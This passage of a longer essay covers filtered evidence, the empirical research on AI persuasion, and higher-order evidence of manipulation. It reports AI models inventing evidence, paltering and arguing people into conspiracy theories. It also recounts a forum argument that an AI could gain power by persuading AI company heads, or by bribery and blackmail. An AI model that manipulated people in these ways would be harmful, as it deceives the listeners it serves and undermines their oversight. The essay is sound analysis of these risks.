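Something similar can happen to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one could divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this might reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The danger is in hearing a long list of surprising consequences from someone who decided in advance which statement to discredit.

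### Why predicting the troll does not help

The mathematician might hope to protect herself by learning how the troll chooses his theorems. If she already knew that *x* implied the next theorem, his proof would not change her credence. Demski showed that this defense fails even against a troll who follows a simple, fixed routine. He goes through all the theorems in order, *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on, and proves each time that *x* implies the next one. After *n* proofs:

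odds of *x* = original odds × P(*y*₁ and *y*₂ and … and *y*ₙ | *x*)

Her credence in *x* would survive only if this probability stayed above some positive number forever. She would then assign positive probability to *x* and all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. A program that chose statements at random according to her credences would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. The probability must therefore shrink to zero, and so must her credence in *x*. She may be unable to prevent this even with far more computing power than the troll.

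The reasoner could prove each theorem just before the persuader presented it, but if she looked for it because she expected him to present it, he would still control what she learned. She is safe from him if she proves theorems faster than he does and in an order he does not influence. Even then, she could mislead herself by choosing a bad order.

### A prior that resists trolling

Sam Eisenstat found a way for a Bayesian to avoid being trolled. In his approach, a mathematician imagines that nature draws statements one at a time from a fixed probability distribution, skipping any that simple logic shows to contradict those already drawn. When someone proves a statement to her, she updates not only on the fact that it is true but also on the fact that it was drawn next.

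This sets a lower limit on every credence. If nature draws *x* with probability 0.001, then as long as *x* is undecided, it has at least that chance of being the next statement drawn, so her credence in it can never fall below 0.001. There is also an upper limit, because nature might draw the negation of *x*. Demski's post also includes a proof that her credences eventually settle, and that where they settle depends on which statements she is shown in the long run, not on their order.

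The protection is weak for most statements. The probabilities of all the statements must add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a floor of 1% or higher. For all but a finite number of statements, the floor is below one in a million, and the troll may still be able to move her credence very far before it settles.

She also learns little from patterns, so a thousand true examples of a regularity give her little reason to expect another. No matter how many statements of one kind the troll selects, she expects the next to come from the same fixed distribution and never begins to suspect him. Logical induction, which sets credences much as a betting market sets prices, also avoids trolling, but it does not update strictly by Bayes' rule.

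### When modelling the sender is impossible

Eisenstat's method resembles the advice in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* to update on the sender's choice to show a fact as well as on the fact. But his mathematician has only one simple theory of how the sender chooses. Demski later considered a listener who takes many theories seriously, and argued that she cannot meet four conditions at once:

- She has a rich hypothesis space, which means that she gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a program could generate.
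- She trusts him to say only true things, though he may leave things out.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, so her credences in a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- A program could calculate her credences.

Demski presents this as a theorem or conjecture and only sketches the proof. Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of arithmetic. The listener gives some probability to his listing them all, and after enough theorems this probability can rise above 50%. She then thinks it more than 50% likely that he will eventually state any given theorem. Since she believes whatever he says, she must already give every theorem a credence above 50%. By minimal consistency, she must give every refutable statement a credence below 50%. Her credences would again separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, so no program could calculate her credences.

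The argument does not require complete trust. If she were 99% sure that he would state every theorem and thought each of his statements at least 90% likely to be true, she would have to give every theorem a credence of at least 89%, and the same contradiction would follow.

The speaker in this argument is neither deceptive nor hard to understand. The listener may have a perfect model of him among her hypotheses and be able to predict his next statement, but she cannot work out all the consequences his future statements have for what she should believe now. The full Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence can therefore be impossible even when the filter is simple.

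These proofs concern reasoners with an exact credence in every statement of arithmetic, whereas people have no opinion about most such statements and can leave some of their beliefs inconsistent. The proofs rule out a perfect general method, but a receiver may still have methods that work well on the questions she faces. They do not show that ordinary arguments are usually misleading, or that a clever speaker can make a person believe anything by telling the truth. They also do not measure how far a selection of true facts could change someone's mind about a tax or a medicine, and they give no reason to doubt a short argument whose every step the receiver can check.

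*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, considers a reader whose news sources belong to two camps. Each camp contains some reliable sources that report accurately but selectively, and she does not know which ones they are. If either camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable, so she has to judge the sources and the facts together. With 20 sources, each either reliable or unreliable, there are about a million combinations to consider, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A computer could easily check a million, so this is not the kind of impossibility that Demski describes, but a person reading the news could not. If she takes the shortcut of judging each new source by what she already believes, she may end up in whichever camp she heard first.

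## What experiments show about AI persuasion and truth

Experiments can measure the success rates that the earlier calculations had to assume, and many recent ones use AI as the persuader. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments that included 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

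AI was more persuasive than every group of people it faced. The table gives the results in points on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

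The debaters were a strong comparison group. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses for persuading people. In about eight more hours of coaching, they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

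AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it can produce in a given time. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human groups and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

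That correlation does not explain why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. A long list may also just make a case look strong, which a careful listener would want to resist. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, they could not tell which mattered more.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers competed against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

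Most of these effects faded. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. On the policy questions, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

### More information, less of it accurate

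A persuader might succeed only when they are right, so persuasive power alone is not a reason for distrust. Experiments therefore have to measure accuracy as well as persuasion.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

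About 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

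The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to make 25 claims in a conversation, instead of fewer than ten, may run short of accurate ones. The trade-off also does not always hold. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and had no clear effect on their persuasiveness.

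In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that he had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. So finding a single factual claim convincing in a fast conversation may be almost no evidence that it is true. Neither study could measure whether people's final opinions were closer to the truth, because policy opinions have no known correct answer to compare them with.

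### Arguing people into false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and assigned an AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI arguing against a theory was nearly always defending the true position. The table shows how far the average belief moved toward the AI's side on a 0–100 scale. The last column divides the shift away from the theories by the shift toward them.

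| AI persuader | Toward the theory | Away from it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o argued people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. In the first experiment, participants also thought the AI promoting the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the AI debunking it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

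A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its false claims, lowered that participant's belief to 10%. Corrections generally worked well, leaving average belief in the first experiment 5.8 points below its starting level. But they came immediately and followed an admission that the AI had misled people. Someone misled by a persuader outside an experiment will seldom get an immediate correction or such an admission.

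The instruction to argue accurately worked partly because it changed what the model argued. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it did not really do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. In the rest, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard model at promoting the theory. The instruction made no significant difference to how well the model argued against conspiracy theories.

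Accurate claims can also mislead. In the first two experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The clever arguer in the diamond example uses the same method, and a listener who checked each claim separately would find little wrong.

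Safeguards differed greatly among the newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims supporting the theories were false. Developers can evidently make a model much more persuasive when it is right than when it is wrong, but a listener usually cannot tell whether they have done so.

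People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced the share who would post in its favor, while arguments for it had little effect on posting, even where participants' private belief in it rose.

### From belief change to a likelihood ratio

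If an AI's chance of convincing someone is proportional to the average shift it produces, the ratios in the table are also rough estimates of the likelihood ratios. Being convinced by standard GPT-4o would then raise a credence of 10% only to about 11%, and being convinced by the version told to argue accurately would raise it to 21%. The participants had all chosen theories they were unsure about, so the ratios might be higher for people with firmer knowledge.

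A large change in belief may be somewhat better evidence that the persuader is right than a small one, at least with this kind of persuader. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and 7% did when it argued for it. A shift that large had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, while average shifts had a ratio close to 1. Some of the difference may arise because participants started at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise.

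In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to steer quiz takers toward one of two answers. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4.

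Those ratios include what the quiz takers already knew. Someone who could answer 70% of the questions alone and ignored every message would agree with 70% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 2.3 with no contribution from the arguments. The experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues described earlier comes closer to isolating the arguments' effect, because they separately analyzed the questions where students were unsure. The ratio for those questions was 0.93.

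Greater persuasive power also limits the likelihood ratio. If a persuader succeeds with a fraction *q* of false claims, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*q*, even if he succeeds with every true one. In the policy experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. If an AI could do as well with falsehoods, the ratio for a conversion would be at most 2.1. If it succeeded with 90% of falsehoods, the ratio would be at most 1.1.

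### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these people had agreed to discuss a topic, which either they or the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

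Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

The covert arguments rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Even among users who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. In a typical covert conversation that raised the subject, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

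Users rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could get larger effects by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but that would also make it easier to catch.

Their experiment may overstate or understate what a determined company could do. Few people have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to keep using the chatbot. But the chatbot had instructions to be restrained, nobody had trained it specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

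Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, expected modest effects for similar reasons. He argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that political views are hard to change, attention is scarce, and people discount information from sources they dislike. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary chatbot use does little harm. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) studied British participants who researched political topics with chatbots or a search engine, and concluded that the move to AI may not increase belief in political misinformation.

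A chatbot that rarely persuades anyone may still persuade equally well with truths and falsehoods, so a small effect does not imply a high likelihood ratio. The field experiment instead bears on what share of the arguments a person meets are optimized. In the earlier formula for mixed populations, that share determines how much an unknown sender's argument is worth. A chatbot user seems to have more reason for suspicion when a conversation turns into a long, one-sided case than when she asks for help with a spreadsheet.

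### Listeners, subjects and relationships not yet tested

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and none of the experiments tested specialists on their own subject. In the comparison with human experts, AI's lead in persuasion was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures don't measure how well knowledgeable people could tell good arguments from bad. A climate scientist arguing with an AI about climate data might show a much higher likelihood ratio than any reported here, or the AI might know the literature better than the scientist does.

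Arguments about values are even harder to assess. Whether a country should introduce a basic income depends partly on what the policy would do and partly on how much fairness or independence matters. Researchers can measure whether an argument changes someone's view of how much these values matter, but they cannot calculate how often it misleads unless they already know the right answer. The finding that facts persuade better than moral appeals comes from policy debates and may not apply to people's basic commitments.

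The largest gap in the evidence concerns long relationships. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and even the field experiment lasted only twelve weeks. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's influence declined over a ten-question quiz, apparently because people learned that it was unreliable. But that version of Claude had been instructed to mislead them on about half the questions. An adviser that gave excellent advice for two years and then lied once would give its user no such warning. Her experience would suggest a very high likelihood ratio just before the lie. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Epistemic Risks* that people who hand over more of their thinking to AI may become less able to think for themselves, which would make a lie harder to catch.

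### Could an AI persuade anyone of anything?

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would bring the likelihood ratio down to 1 on every subject, including those its listeners know well. None of the experiments found an AI nearly that persuasive. About half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. The dispute is about whether more capable systems could become that persuasive.

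A post on the forum LessWrong, *slightly super persuasion will do*, argues that AIs could become persuasive enough to be dangerous. It points out that Lenin, Napoleon and other leaders gained control of whole nations, and that an AI could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Chatbots have already drawn some users into delusions that damaged their lives. An AI might not need to persuade everybody if it could win over the head of a company that builds AI.

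Current optimization methods are also crude. The selection procedure in the 2025 study chose only one reply at a time, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard its gains as a lower bound. A system that planned over months, or tested its arguments on an accurate simulation of the listener, would have many more ways to find a persuasive argument.

The historical examples are weaker than they look because those leaders also relied on force and took advantage of wars and crises, and most people with similar ambitions failed. The author accepts that luck played a part but thinks a patient AI could wait for a crisis or help cause one. The author also concedes that the users who became deluded were probably more vulnerable than most. A friend of the author's objected that people, unlike software, adapt to new forms of manipulation and push back.

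One commenter doubted that AI would soon be much more persuasive than people, because evolution has selected people for persuasive ability much more strongly than for mathematics. AI has since beaten elite debaters in text, so people had not reached the limit of persuasive ability. But AI lost its lead when it was held to human speed and length, which gives the objection some support. If AI had been winning with words that no human could think of, it should have kept some of its lead under those limits.

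AI's present advantage may also be hard to extend. In the 2026 experiments, persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling, such as from 12 claims to 37, was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation, and few people could take them in. Larger models bring similarly modest gains. The 2025 study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. Both trends come from single conversations about policy, so they are weak evidence about an AI that someone has relied on for years.

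A commenter on another LessWrong post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, concluded that the most effective way to persuade people is to bribe or blackmail them, and that AI will eventually be very good at this because it can find out what each person wants and fears. But people can give in to blackmail without being convinced of anything, so discounting the blackmailer's arguments would not protect them.

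## Evidence of being manipulated and whether it overrides the argument

Anyone who reads about these experiments learns that a skilled persuader could probably convince her of some falsehoods. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it is about how well she can judge first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question. They disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change her mind about the question itself.

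The standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot named Aisha. She is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, but she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, and her evidence does support that answer. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at her altitude get the right answer only half the time.

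*Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (DiPaolo, 2016) gives a version with figures. A full tank lasts 20,000 miles and the pilot's tank is three-quarters full, so she can fly another 15,000. Hawaii was 16,000 miles away when she set out and she has flown 5,000, which leaves 11,000. Her arithmetic is right, but after a hypoxia warning it seems reckless to rely on it and head out over the Pacific.

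### From the cockpit to the conversation

Suppose a speaker gives a listener an argument for moving her savings into a certain fund, and she can find nothing wrong with it. A reliable source then tells her that the speaker can convince people like her of anything, true or false. Like the pilot, she has learned nothing new about the question she was trying to answer. But she now knows that an answer can easily seem right to her when it is wrong. Rechecking the argument won't help, because it would seem right to her whether or not it was.

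Other people may still be justified in trusting the same reasoning. A controller on the ground can do the pilot's arithmetic and trust the result, and an accountant who is good at checking financial arguments might reasonably accept the speaker's.

The comparison is limited because the speaker pushes the listener toward one answer, while hypoxia does not bias the pilot toward either. As DiPaolo points out, the warning would undermine the pilot's belief just as much if she had concluded that she was short of fuel. But if the speaker had failed to convince the listener, learning how persuasive he usually is would give her no reason to doubt her refusal and some reason to be more confident in it.

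Hypoxia damages the pilot's reasoning, but a speaker may leave the listener's reasoning intact and mislead her by choosing which facts she reasons from. The pilot can descend, recover and recalculate because thin air does not adapt to her precautions, while a speaker might adapt to a listener's. The pilot also has a figure for her own error rate, which a listener seldom has.

### Three kinds of defeat

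Philosophers use the word "defeater" for information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The table shows the three main kinds.

| Kind of defeater | Standard example | What the listener might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Someone who has seen only white swans learns that there is a black one | The fund has lost money in most years |
| Undercutting | Someone looking at a wall that appears red learns that a red light is shining on it | The speaker would have left out any bad years |
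| Higher-order | A pilot who has done a calculation learns that she may have hypoxia | People like her miss most errors in financial arguments |

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes an automated reasoning system, defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the premise would be true only if the conclusion were. The listener has such a reason if the speaker would have sounded just as convincing about a bad fund.

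Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall can still think she was right to trust her eyes until then. A pilot who is warned that she may be short of oxygen has reason to think that her belief that she has enough fuel was never justified, even though it was. This makes higher-order defeat hard to fit into ordinary probability theory. A wall that looks red is less likely to be red if a red light is shining on it, but fuel for 15,000 miles is enough for 11,000 whether or not the pilot is short of oxygen. A reasoner who had the pilot's evidence and saw all its logical consequences would therefore remain certain that she has enough.

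The kind of defeater the listener has depends on how the speaker persuades. If he selects true facts, her belief is undercut because the facts she heard may not support the conclusion once the omitted ones are included, so she needs the omitted facts. If he relies on errors she cannot see, she has higher-order evidence that she may be misjudging the argument, and she needs a more reliable way to check it. Philosophers who reject higher-order defeat can still accept undercutting, so their objections matter most when the speaker relies on hidden errors.

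### Matching credence to reliability

On one influential view, the pilot's credence should match her reliability. The philosopher Roger White formulated a version of this view called the Calibration Rule. Under this rule, when someone draws a conclusion from evidence, her confidence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. The pilot's credence should therefore fall to 50%.

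The rule needs care because the reliability of a result depends partly on how common each answer is. Suppose that pilots at a somewhat lower altitude are right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct. A pilot there who initially thought it equally likely that she had enough fuel or too little should be 80% sure of her result. But if nine in ten planes on her route carry enough, she should be 97% sure she has enough if she calculates that she does, and only 31% sure she is short if she calculates that she is. At the higher altitude, where her calculation is no better than a coin toss, she should return to thinking it 90% likely that she has enough.

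The listener should likewise return to the credence she had before the speaker began if he convinces people like her of true and false claims equally often. This also follows from the earlier likelihood calculations. If she thought beforehand that one in five such funds was a good investment, she should now give this one a 20% chance of being a good investment, however certain she feels.

None of this works if the pilot can use her calculation to judge how reliable she was. She could reason that she has enough fuel, so she calculated correctly, so she must be immune to hypoxia. The Independence principle rules this out by requiring her to set the disputed reasoning aside when she assesses her reliability. Likewise, the listener may not use the speaker's argument that the fund is good to conclude that he is being honest this time.

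The listener can still use other evidence. Adam Elga, who defends a similar principle for disagreements between people, allows facts about the circumstances, such as how much coffee each person has had and whether the problem makes a particular mistake likely. She could consider the speaker's record, who pays him, and how well people like her judge financial arguments. She can also use some facts about the argument itself. If it is three lines of simple arithmetic, she can expect to judge it correctly, because people like her seldom get that wrong. But under the principle, she can't count the fact that each step seems right to her as evidence for the argument.

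Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, doubts that people can set reasoning aside because someone gives them a reason to. If a woman is offered £100 to raise her arm, she can do it for the money. If she is offered £100 to raise it for a non-financial reason, she arguably cannot take up the offer. Similarly, a warning may give a listener a reason to ignore an argument without enabling her to form her belief on another basis. If she cannot do that, she might do better to write down her credence before the conversation and return to it afterwards.

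Lowering one's confidence also predictably makes people who reasoned well less accurate. Suppose 100 pilots receive the warning, each 99% sure of her answer, and only 50 of them are right. If they all stay 99% sure, their average squared error is 0.49. If they all drop to 50%, the average falls to 0.25, but the error of the 50 who were right rises from almost zero to 0.25. Miriam Schoenfield explains such cases by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave at 10:30 but always runs late may do best to plan on leaving at 10. Similarly, a pilot who knows how often pilots fail should plan to doubt her calculation, even though she should plan to trust it if she could be sure of reasoning perfectly.

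### Rules without end

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no satisfactory set of rules could accommodate higher-order defeat. Suppose the pilot's rule is to believe what her calculations support unless she has a hypoxia warning. She might then get evidence that she is misapplying the exception, so the rule would need a further exception, and so on. Ranking the rules does not help, because she could also get evidence that she has ranked them wrongly. The series can end only with a rule that no evidence can defeat. But if one rule can be immune to defeat, the original rule about trusting her calculations might as well be immune too.

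The final rule might be a complete list of the right responses to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that such a list would be too complicated to follow, and that a trusted oracle could tell someone using it that its advice for her present situation was wrong. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that the oracle's statement changes the situation. Once a trusted oracle denies that a modestly supported belief is justified, the belief is no longer justified, so a correct list would recommend withholding judgment. Conee adds that a theory can explain what makes beliefs justified without giving instructions that anyone could follow.

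This may save the theory from contradiction, but a listener still needs to know what to do. A friend may warn her about the speaker, a colleague may tell her that the friend suspects everyone, and somebody else may doubt the colleague. Joshua Schechter suggests that people with limited abilities may stop once they have done what they can. That is probably the best available answer, although it leaves open how much checking is enough.

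A principle of distrust can also undermine itself. If Alexander's essay convinces a reader to distrust convincing essays in general, she has the same reason to distrust his. But if she therefore abandons the principle, the essay can convince her again. Elga replies that such principles must exempt themselves, while David Christensen thinks that people should keep following a correct principle even when they have good reason to doubt it. Other philosophers say that one can be committed to a principle without believing it. On this view, a listener can adopt distrust as a policy and judge it by its results, much as Alexander counted the cranks who had convinced him.

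### Keeping the belief anyway

Lasonen-Aarnio and several other philosophers defend level-splitting, the view that each piece of evidence affects only the beliefs it bears on directly. On this view, the pilot should stay confident that she has enough fuel while believing that her evidence probably does not support this. Similarly, a listener who has heard a sound argument should believe that the fund is a good investment and also that she probably has no good reason to think so.

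Such a pair of beliefs is hard to act on sensibly. Whiting describes a detective who believes that a butler is innocent and also that this belief is irrational. The detective decides to release the butler and advises colleagues to prevent the release. Our listener would similarly order the transfer and ask her bank to block it.

Sophie Horowitz objects that level-splitting would also allow people to establish their own reliability without checking anything, which philosophers call bootstrapping. The pilot could do a series of calculations, believe each result, note that she had been right every time and conclude that she had never been impaired. The listener could do the same for the speaker. Suppose she thinks it 99% likely that he is right only half the time and 1% likely that he is always right. He gives her ten arguments, all of which happen to be sound, and she believes each conclusion.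 By her count he has been right ten times out of ten, and the chance of that is only 1 in 1,024 if he is right half the time. She should then be 91% sure that he is always right. Yet she has checked his conclusions only against his own arguments, and she could now lose all her savings by believing an eleventh.

Steadfast views avoid the split. On these views, the pilot should dismiss the warning altogether and believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Michael Titelbaum, who holds a similar position, argues that a rational person is never mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation. On such a view, the listener should accept the speaker's argument if it is sound and reject it if it is not. That may describe an ideal reasoner, but it does not help a listener who cannot tell whether the argument is sound. The usual objection is that the view is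 dogmatic, and that a pilot who set off over the ocean with a plane full of passengers after the warning would be shockingly irresponsible.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Lasonen-Aarnio grants that a pilot who ignores the warning shows a disposition likely to serve her badly in the long run, even if her belief is correct this time. Christensen accepts that lowering her confidence violates a real requirement to believe what her evidence entails, but thinks it is her best response. A listener who knows she cannot judge the argument therefore has good reason to lower her confidence in its conclusion, even if philosophers never agree on whether her evidence still supports it.

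### When bad arguments flood the market

Ari Deller, a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, wrote *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*. As McKenna (2026) reconstructs his case in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, Deller argues that developers can train AI to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. Training AI to be truthful will be harder, because people will increasingly lack the knowledge to judge its answers. AI will therefore get better at arguing for any conclusion, and a large share of persuasive arguments will be bad. Persuasiveness will then no longer indicate that an argument is good. This undercuts the beliefs people form through AI-generated arguments, so even the true ones are not knowledge.

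Deller compares arguments to diamonds, which jewelers used to identify by how well they conduct heat. Moissanite passes the same test, but the test became unreliable only when manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite in the 1990s. Deller does not rely on the mere possibility of error, since that would cast doubt on nearly every belief.

The experiments described earlier give his premises mixed support. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and length. Costello and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made its persuasiveness depend more on truth, at least on questions whose answers are already well known.

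McKenna thinks that Deller's conclusion does not require AI to be more persuasive than people. It is enough that AI can easily produce arguments as persuasive as those of skilled people, on every side of every question, in numbers that nobody could properly examine. Similarly, moissanite made the heat test for diamonds unreliable just by passing it as well as diamonds do. McKenna also points out that intellectuals argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, which means many of their arguments must be bad too. McKenna suggests that if we can still learn from intellectuals, it is because they produce arguments slowly.

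Quantity alone does not make a persuasive argument worth less, however. If 60 of the 100 persuasive arguments on some question are good, and AI adds 900 more of which 540 are good, the share of good ones is still 60%. If only 270 of the new ones are good, the share falls to 33%. Moissanite caused trouble because manufacturers added fakes without adding diamonds. McKenna's point about scrutiny is stronger, since people with ten times as many arguments to read will check a smaller share of them.

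The defeat would also be less pervasive than Deller suggests. A jeweler who knows where a stone came from does not need the heat test. Harris (2024) similarly argues in *Higher-order misinformation* that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images made with AI, do not by themselves weaken the evidence of a recording that reaches people through a channel they trust, however many deepfakes there are. A specialist reading a colleague's paper in her own field can usually rely on both the source and her own checking. Deller's argument is strongest for someone who can rely on neither, such as a voter reading an anonymous post about monetary policy.

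### Planted suspicion

A warning about manipulation may itself be chosen for its effect. Someone who wants a listener to reject a sound argument can make her think its author was manipulating her, without having to find a flaw in the argument. Because higher-order defeat does not depend on what a belief is about, the same accusation can be used against any argument, even by someone who does not understand the subject.

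Lawyers do something similar openly. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that the main goal of cross-examination is higher-order defeat of a witness's testimony. An opposing lawyer has a motive to make the witness look unreliable even if the witness is telling the truth. Jurors at least know which side the lawyer is on, whereas someone who reads online that a scientist is a paid propagandist often doesn't know who started the rumor.

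People can spread unwarranted suspicion without meaning to mislead anyone. Some researchers think that misinformation is much rarer and less influential than most people believe. Harris argues that if they are right, many alarming reports about misinformation are themselves misleading higher-order evidence, because they lead people to underestimate the reasons in favor of opposing views. Harris also mentions a January 2024 robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage people from voting in a Democratic primary. A Democratic operative reportedly commissioned it and claimed to be drawing attention to the political dangers of AI.

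De Wynter and Yuan (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. That may be sensible caution, but someone could exploit it by spreading a rumor that a chatbot wrote a human opponent's speech. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports no evidence that an AI became less persuasive when the researchers described it as an expert, implying that it was human. The facts the AI offered seem to have mattered more than the label. An accusation of deliberate manipulation is more serious than a label, though, and might weaken an argument's influence more.

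### What should count as evidence of manipulation

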